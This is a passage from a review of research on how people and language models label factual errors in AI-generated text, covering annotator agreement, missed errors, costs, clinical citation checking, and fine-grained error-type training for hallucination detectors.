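Annotators who mark spans can disagree about where an error is as well as what kind it is. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowd workers check 496 short hotel descriptions, written by a language model, against the fuller descriptions they summarised. The workers marked content as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two groups covered the same texts, and the researchers scored one group's marks against the other's.

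| Source texts | F1 if the marks overlap | F1 if the type must also match |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Shorter | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Annotators disagreed mostly about location, so dropping the three types would not have produced good annotations. Requiring the same type then removed about 40% of the remaining matches for longer texts and over 60% for shorter ones. In *HalluScope* (2026), which has 12 categories, annotators also usually agreed that a span was wrong but sometimes disagreed about its type.

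However, the hotel study is weak evidence about careful annotators. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which used an advertisement for a Dubai hotel with views of the Hudson River. Specialists at the travel company trivago reviewed 20 marks of each type and found no error in slightly over half of them. The workers had often marked correct information, probably because they couldn't find it in the source. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging subjective errors against long texts.

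Annotators can also apply one label correctly but miss others that fit. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, studied the labelling of harmful conversations, where several categories can apply at once. They examined 91 cases in which most human annotators disagreed with most of the models given the same definitions. In some of these, the annotators had treated the task as single-label. For example, they marked a conversation as "financial harm" but not also as non-violent crime.

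The same habit would undermine a multi-label scheme for factual errors. If annotators recorded only the first error in each claim, claims would rarely appear to contain two kinds of error.

### Errors that nobody marks

Annotators can only classify the errors they notice, and they can miss most of them. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. In 1,741 sections, at least two people checked the text and all of them agreed that it contained a claim. Agreement on whether these sections contained an error was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15), and everyone agreed there was an error in only six.

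GPT-5 then searched the same answers and flagged another 389 sections. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately adjudicated these sections, along with those the first annotators had disagreed on and a few others. The table gives precision and recall for the first annotators and for GPT-5, measured against each group's decisions.

| Checker | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
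| One first-pass annotator | Medical experts | 87% | 21% |
| One first-pass annotator | Fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Medical experts | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

A single annotator thus found about one error in five. Errors missing from the reference set also lower a good checker's measured precision, because they count as false alarms when the checker flags them. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all the first annotators agreed, GPT-5's precision was 2%.

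The scores partly favour GPT-5, since its suggestions helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. The adjudicators also read the comments attached to each suggestion and may have accepted mistaken suggestions because the comments were persuasive. Their judgements were not a firm standard either. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both judged, but they called nearly all of these faulty, so alpha was only 0.05.

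The problem also appears in MedExpert, an earlier collection of annotated medical answers. Cecil and Freedman had experts review sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had left unmarked. The experts found errors in 78% of them, although they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert does. A long list of categories is unlikely to explain what the original annotators missed in the answers about cystic fibrosis and infections. Those annotators judged whether each section was accurate, chose among only four kinds of problem (factual correctness, certainty, risk and urgency) and commented on what was wrong. Cecil and Freedman then reduced these judgments to a single verdict on whether the section contained an error. Projects with coarse labels therefore also need a second search for errors.

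### What annotation costs

None of these studies timed the same people applying both coarse and finer labels to the same claims, so the published figures don't show how much time or money finer labels add. They suggest that reading the evidence takes more time than choosing a label. SciHal's specialists took an average of seven minutes per claim with eight labels. Niwa and colleagues' annotators, who had fewer labels but up to ten web pages to search, took about nine minutes per claim, at $7.50 each. MEMERAG's English annotations took about 25 hours for 250 questions, or three and a half minutes per sentence, with a limit of five passages and software that highlighted the relevant parts.

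Adjudication adds to the cost of annotation, but only part of that added cost comes from finer labels. In SciHal's disputed half, the two experts disagreed on 1,108 claims with three labels and 1,385 with eight, so a third expert had about 25% more disagreements to settle with eight labels. The true increase may be larger, because the first expert and the model also have more ways to disagree with eight labels, which sends more claims to a second expert.

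Annotators are also expensive. SciHal needed specialists in five fields, and FINAL needed experts to rewrite about a quarter of the explanations it inherited. Schmidtová and colleagues used cheaper crowd workers but still spent almost £800, including three pilot studies, on annotations that were wrong about half the time.

Rare categories may be the largest burden specific to fine labels. "Missing information" makes up only 2.1% of SciHal's claims, even though the dataset contains deliberately inserted errors. Collecting 100 examples would therefore mean labeling about 4,800 claims, which would take 560 hours at seven minutes each, before a second annotator checks any of them. In *How Are Citations Wrong*, "partial evidence" covers 25 of 1,453 citations. With so few examples, a team can neither train a model well on the category nor measure reliably whether annotators agree on it. Coarse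 labels avoid this work but leave dropped conditions uncounted.

### Ways to improve agreement

Since most of SciHal's disagreements concern support, a clearer definition of "supported" should help more than a better list of errors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) show in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that this definition can determine whether an answer passes. Suppose the reference answer to a question about the Eastmere Bridge is "1931", and a model answers "1931, with two lanes". The answer fails under *reference faithfulness* because the reference doesn't mention lanes, but it passes under *factual correctness* if the bridge does have two lanes. Two annotators with written instructions to judge factual correctness reached a kappa of 0.81 on 300 short answers. Their task was easier than SciHal's, but the instructions also specified how to treat true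 additions, which SciHal's annotators handled inconsistently.

Guiding annotators through a fixed series of questions also seems to help, mainly with the coarse decision. In MEMERAG's first pilot, annotators chose from a list of error types and agreed very little. Cruz Blandón and colleagues cut the list to three, but AC1 was still only 0.45. AC1 for the coarse verdict reached 0.81 after they added a flow chart, separate coarse and fine levels, and an option for cases that were hard to determine. They made these changes together, so the results don't show which one mattered most. Even with the flow chart, agreement on specific reasons remained low.

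Training is also associated with higher agreement in a wider body of annotation work. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined results from 96 studies of word meanings, pronunciation and intonation. Average agreement was 86% after intensive training, 75% after light training and 70% without any. Agreement was slightly lower when there were more categories, perhaps partly because these are raw percentages and chance matches become rarer as categories are added. Experts and novices agreed equally often overall, though experts agreed more often on word meanings. Only five studies reported intensive training, and none of the 96 dealt with factual errors.

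A project can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each category so that annotators don't settle for one. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, did this with language models and very detailed definitions, including one for harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. When judging a user's intent for non-violent crime, three humans failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and three models on 84. For harassment, the figures were closer, at 43 and 38. The models' consistency doesn't prove that their labels are right, because they may share misunderstandings. Separate questions also take human annotators longer, and checking a claim against twelve definitions is tedious.

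Merging categories that people confuse takes less effort but does little by itself to raise agreement. If SciHal merged its related and unrelated labels, and also merged missing information with misinterpretation, agreement on the disputed claims would rise only from 44% to 48%. The first merger would lose little information because the experts could hardly tell the two labels apart, but the second would again hide cases where a claim drops a condition.

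A project can also measure how well its annotators find errors as they work. *DeepFact* (2026) describes such a check on specialists with doctoral-level knowledge who verified AI-written research reports. The researchers altered real sentences to introduce known errors, added some sentences that the sources clearly supported, and hid these test items among the others, where they made up a quarter of each batch. Researchers can use such items to measure how many errors an annotator misses, including errors that everyone overlooks, which agreement scores cannot reveal. If they record the error type of each altered sentence, they can also see which types annotators fail to recognise. The drawback is that annotators spend a quarter of their time on claims whose answers the researchers already know.

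## Whether error categories help systems find and repair errors

Finer labels are worth the extra work only if people can do more with them than with coarse ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed test of this in *Verifiable by Construction*. They recorded a verdict and a reason for each failure, then looked for the missing evidence. They asked 14 language models 222 questions about heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, which GPT-4o-mini had written from four American clinical guidelines. Every model received the same guideline sections to answer from. The models had to reply in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short word-for-word quotation, so that a busy nurse or doctor could check it on the spot.

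### Why quotations fell short

The checking had four steps:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that state a clinical claim.
2. A program checked that each claim had a quotation and that the quoted words really appear in the guideline, apart from small differences in formatting.
3. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the question, the claim and its quotations, and nothing else. It decided whether the quotations support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.
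4. If support was missing or incomplete, the judge chose one of four reasons.

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims. It attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of them, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The table sorts the 645 claims that had a genuine quotation and adds the label each would get under a three-way scheme.

| What the judge found | Three-way label | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| The quotations support the whole claim. | Supported | 244 |
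| The claim adds something that the quotations lack. | Neutral | 347 |
| The claim makes a recommendation stronger. | Neutral | 40 |
| The claim covers a wider group of patients. | Neutral | 9 |
| The claim turns an association into a cause. | Neutral | 5 |
| The quotations contradict the claim. | Contradicted | 0 |

A report that used only the support, neutral and contradict labels would list 244 supported claims, 401 neutral ones and no contradictions. A developer could see from it that the quotations often fail to support the claims, but not that additions outnumber exaggerated recommendations by almost nine to one.

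The word "addition" suggests that the model made something up, which is usually wrong here. One answer says that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gives the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week. An editor who saw only the quotation might delete the week, even though the guideline may well give it elsewhere.

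Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. For each of the 345 partly supported claims with an addition, they had the judge search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had received for a passage stating the missing part. It found one for 316 of them, which raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. Most of the faults were therefore in the choice of quotation, and quoting more repaired them. Ansari and Liza found much the same with logic puzzles, where most failed steps passed once the checker could use all the premises. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because only the judge decided that the recovered passages supplied what was missing, although a program confirmed that they occur in the guidelines.

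The second search separated the missing quotations from the possible inventions, since both kinds had the same category. The category did help to choose which claims to search for, because more text will not usually justify an exaggerated recommendation. But searching for all 399 partly supported claims would have taken only 54 more searches, so a verdict of partial support would have been nearly as useful as the reasons for it.

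The same verdict would have been enough to suggest another remedy. In a further test, the models had to copy a passage supporting every point of the claim, instead of the short passage the original instruction asked for. For Opus 5, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Some of that rise may be chance, since two repeat runs with the original instruction gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The gain is about 13 percentage points over the average of the three runs with the original instruction.

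Sentence length also matters, and none of the labels records it. The quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's cited claims of under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Length doesn't explain everything, because the rates for GPT-5.4's claims of the same lengths were 81% and 72%. A developer trying to improve Opus 5's answers would still learn something from this breakdown that a list of error types couldn't show.

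### How far to trust the reasons

Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 70 claims themselves without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed closely with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.858 and 0.810) and with each other (0.853). These figures cover three verdicts: full support, partial support, and neither. They don't cover the four reasons, so they don't measure whether the judge could tell an addition from an exaggeration.

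Two other judges gave their own reasons for the same claims by Opus 5, and the results differ.

| Reason | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 347 | 356 | 426 |
| Stronger recommendation | 40 | 22 | 20 |
| Wider group of patients | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Association turned into cause | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 401 | 393 | 453 |

All three judges found that additions were by far the most common error, so a developer can rely on that finding. The number of exaggerated recommendations is much less certain, since two of the judges found only about half as many as the first.

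Comparisons between models seem more reliable than the counts. A new calculation from the published tables puts stronger recommendations at 17% to 21% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's shortfalls, depending on the judge, and 4% to 10% of Opus 5's. The ranges do not overlap, so Gemini's developers have more reason to work on how firmly their model words its advice, which they could not have learned from three-way labels.

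### Testing detectors by type of error

Developers can also use error types to find what a detector misses, without showing the types to an editor. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) did this with AggreFact, which combines human judgements of news summaries from nine datasets and later supplied FineGrainFact's four error types. For the datasets with usable error types, the researchers reduced the many names to those four, which are intrinsic or extrinsic errors in a noun phrase or a predicate.

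No detector was best for every type of error. A detector could also do well on one type of error in summaries of one news source and badly on the same type in summaries of another. The detectors and summarisers are long out of date, so their ranking is only of historical interest. Comparing detectors by error type remains useful, since it also showed how poorly Yamada and Arase's detector catches conflicts with the source.

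Tang and colleagues grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them, as well as by error type. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, the detector QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% for summaries from the oldest systems and 61.6% for those from the newest. The researchers could find this weakness with only two labels because they knew which system had written each summary.

While merging the datasets, the researchers also found 100 summaries that were labeled consistent with the article in one dataset but inconsistent in another, and they had to settle these by hand. They found the boundaries between error types unclear and urged later projects to define the types as earlier ones had. If a detector seems to miss one type more often in one dataset than in another, the annotators may have applied the category differently.

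### Error types in the prompt

A list of error types might also help a model notice errors. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* with a method named FacTax. Their prompt defines five types of error: wrong predicate, wrong entity, wrong circumstance, wrong reference and addition. The model reasons about whether the summary contains any of these, and the summary passes if the model finds none.

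They compared the prompt with a plain question about consistency, using the version of ChatGPT current in early 2024. The scores below are balanced accuracy for news and dialogues, and correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for reports and stories.

| Text summarised | Plain question | With error types |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| BBC news | 69.4 | 72.2 |
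| Dialogues | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| Official reports | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| Stories | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Average | 56.5 | 58.1 |

The average gain is 1.6 points, and most of it comes from one kind of news. The list of error types made results worse on dialogues. A second version of FacTax averaged 59.9, but it also divided long summaries into pieces of about 30 words, so its score isn't due to the error types alone. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without the types averaged only 53.5, which suggests that the types helped guide the reasoning. But the prompts also differ in wording, and results from a single old model are weak evidence about current ones.

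Xu and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on human judgements. It averaged 73.4 on unseen summaries when trained only to judge whether a summary was consistent, and 73.9 when also trained to name the errors. This half-point gain is too small to show that the error types helped. The second version also had more training examples, 26,315 against 16,393, because each summary with known error types supplied two examples instead of one.

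### Training a model to diagnose errors

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, report a much larger gain. Their training data come from a process that creates errors on purpose:

1. A language model summarises a news or encyclopedia article.
2. Other models find the sentences that support each statement, and rewrite any statement that lacks support.
3. A model inserts one error of a chosen type and explains the change.
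4. The process stores the evidence, the type, the explanation and the original sentence, which serves as the correction.

The six error types are those in FRANK, excluding grammar errors. In one example, the process created a circumstance error by changing the construction date of a column in Munich from 1638 to 1714. Other methods turn a forecast into a fact, or merge two sentences so that one person gets credit for what another did. The process produced 15,660 training examples. The test set has 519 examples, of which 252 contain no error.

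The researchers used these data to train two small 8-billion-parameter models, called InFi-Checkers, to go through a text sentence by sentence and write out the evidence, the type of error, an explanation and a correction. They also trained a version on the same examples with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". The table compares three versions of Qwen3-8B on deciding whether a text contains an error. The averages in the first two rows were calculated for this report.

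| Version | FRANK | Average of six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 72 | 74 |
| Trained with two labels | 72 | 70 |
| Trained with six types and full written output | 81 | 84 |

Training with two labels did not improve the model's performance on FRANK and worsened it on the other benchmarks, while the full training improved it in both cases. Bai and colleagues conclude that the fine-grained types are "key to generalization", meaning good performance on texts unlike the training data. But the full training also taught the model to find evidence and explain its answers, so the improvement may not come from the types alone.

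Another of their experiments suggests these extra parts matter a great deal. They removed parts of the output from the Llama 3.1 8B version and measured how often it named the right error type, averaged over the six types and "no error". Always giving the same answer would score 14%.

| What the model writes besides the type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| A separate analysis of each sentence | 30% |
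| An explanation and a correction | 37% |
| The evidence | 54% |
| The evidence, for each sentence | 75% |
| All of these | 91% |

A model that wrote only the error type could hardly do the task, so the gain in the first experiment may come more from the evidence and explanations than from the names of the errors. Testing this would require removing only the names, which neither experiment did.

### Repairing the error

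InFi-Checkers also write corrections. Bai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, assess the corrections in cases where the checker had named the right error type and found the right sentence. The first column of figures gives the average accuracy under that strict test, and the second gives the share of corrections that Gemini rejected.

| Model | Right type and right sentence | Faulty corrections among these |
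|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 45% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 57% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 2.4% |
| InFi-Checker, based on Llama | 85% | 1.8% |
| InFi-Checker, based on Qwen | 88% | 0.9% |

Once a model had diagnosed an error correctly, it nearly always corrected it, even without special training. This is partly because each error was made by slightly changing a correct sentence, so a simple repair always existed. The result may therefore exaggerate how much easier correction is than diagnosis. The claim about aspirin is harder to repair because an editor first has to find out whether the guideline mentions the twelfth week.

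The figures also leave out every case in which the model chose the wrong error type, so they cannot show whether a wrong type leads to a wrong correction. They also cannot show whether the model would have corrected the sentence just as well without naming a type. For instance, if the summary says 1714 and the article says 1638, the model has enough information to correct the year without the label "circumstance error".

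InFi-Checkers assign one error type to each sentence, even when the sentence contains two errors. Bai and colleagues suggest correcting the main error first, then running the checker again to catch the next. An editor who stops after the first correction would miss the other error, just as they would with a single coarse label.

To measure how much a reason helps repair, researchers have to give the same editor the same faulty text with and without the reason. The DeFacto experiment did this for written explanations, which clearly improved the repairs. However, an explanation usually identifies where the error is and often includes the correct information from the source, so the result doesn't show that a category name alone would help.

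Neither the clinical study nor *InFi-Check* includes such a comparison for categories. A fair comparison would mark the faulty words for every editor, because otherwise a category could seem useful only because it helped editors locate the error. Some editors would see only "neutral" or "contradicted", others would also see the category, and others a one-sentence description. The researchers would measure how many errors each group fixed, how many it introduced and how long it took. Dropped conditions would be a good test case, since they leave no faulty words to mark and an editor could learn from the error's name what to look for.

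### How well models name errors

A model's error categories can guide repairs only if they are usually right. The InFi-Checkers' results depend heavily on where the errors came from. The table shows how often the Qwen-based version named the right error type in its own test set and in FRANK, where people classified real errors made by summarisers.

| Type | Own test set | FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 93.5% | 42.2% |
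| Entity | 91.7% | 48.1% |
| Circumstance | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| Coreference | 100.0% | 24.2% |
| Link between statements | 88.9% | 16.7% |
| Not in the article | 96.8% | 10.5% |
| No error | 88.0% | 80.1% |
| Average | 92.3% | 38.7% |

The same process produced the training data and the first test set. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the errors, the checker averaged 81.5%, so it had learned more than the error patterns of the models used to make its training data. Its average fell much further on FRANK, to 38.7%, but no other model that Bai and colleagues tested on FRANK in this way did better. GPT-4o averaged 31.8%.

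FRANK is a harsh test in some ways, because its annotators often disagreed about the type of error, and many summaries contain several errors while the checkers tend to report only one. The lowest score, for material that is not in the source, is still worrying because such material was by far the most common fault in *Face4RAG*. Some of the checkers' mistakes here may be harmless, since FRANK's category for such material overlaps with entity errors. But a developer who counted errors by type would badly underestimate how much the model invents.

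The models that Xu and colleagues trained tended instead to name too many types. On faulty dialogue summaries, the better model named at least one correct type 84% of the time and every correct type 41% of the time, but its list matched the annotators' exactly only 16% of the time. So in about a quarter of cases, it named every type the annotators had marked and at least one they had not, which would send an editor looking for errors that probably aren't there.

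Systems often score low on other benchmarks too. The best entrant in SciHal reached 0.47 with eight labels, and no system tested on AVERITEC could reliably predict the label for conflicting evidence. The task is still hard without error types, since the best score on FINAL, which requires only descriptions, was 0.67.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had six models mark problems in several kinds of text and give each problem a category and a reason. One task used weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data, with six categories such as "contradictory" and "misleading". Another used news articles, with 18 propaganda techniques as the categories. The researchers then checked 216 of the annotations for mistakes, without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly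 correct. A frequent mistake was to find a real problem but put it in the wrong category, such as calling a contradiction incoherent.

People did no better. The researchers judged 108 annotations of the forecasts, descriptions and reports by crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test.

| Judgement | Human annotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 | 16% |
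| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Impossible to decide | 7 | 6% |

Excluding the partly correct and undecidable cases, the workers found 66 real problems and put 17 of them, about a quarter, in the wrong category. The comparison with the models is rough, because the models' sample also included the harder propaganda task. Only one researcher judged each annotation, and the samples are small. Still, the samples are large enough to show that agreement with human annotators is a poor measure of quality on such a task, because a model that disagrees with the workers may be right.

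Written definitions seem to help more than examples. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 against their own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples helped Llama 3.3 but hurt DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues also found that examples of each error type made almost no difference. These results suggest that teams who want a model to assign categories should focus on the definitions and borderline cases.

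Annotating a thousand texts also cost much less with o3-mini ($3.60) than with crowd workers (about $500). At that price, a team could run several models and have a specialist review only the claims on which the models disagree. This would miss mistakes that all the models share.

These models are well behind current ones, and newer benchmarks do not always measure the same skill. For *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) combined six datasets in which people had marked faulty spans, totaling 6,461 texts. To make the datasets compatible, they reduced all the labels, including RAGTruth's four error types, to "hallucinated" or not. The benchmark therefore tests whether a detector can find an error but not whether it can identify its type.

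GPT-5-mini found at least part of 74.9% of the spans that people had marked (7,542 of 10,066). This measure is lenient, since a single shared word counts as a match. To learn why the model had missed the other 2,524 spans, Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort them into five error categories.

| Explanation for the missed span | Share |
|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
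| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Wrong attribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If the first figure is right, about one in six of all the human marks was a mistake, and a detector loses points for ignoring them. But no person checked GPT-5.4's sorting. It may miss the same kinds of errors as GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same developer, so it could have dismissed some subtle but real errors as bad labels. Overgeneralisation accounts for about 40% of the misses it accepted as real errors. A developer could have people check a sample of the 64%, then use the 40% figure to decide which errors to add to the training data.
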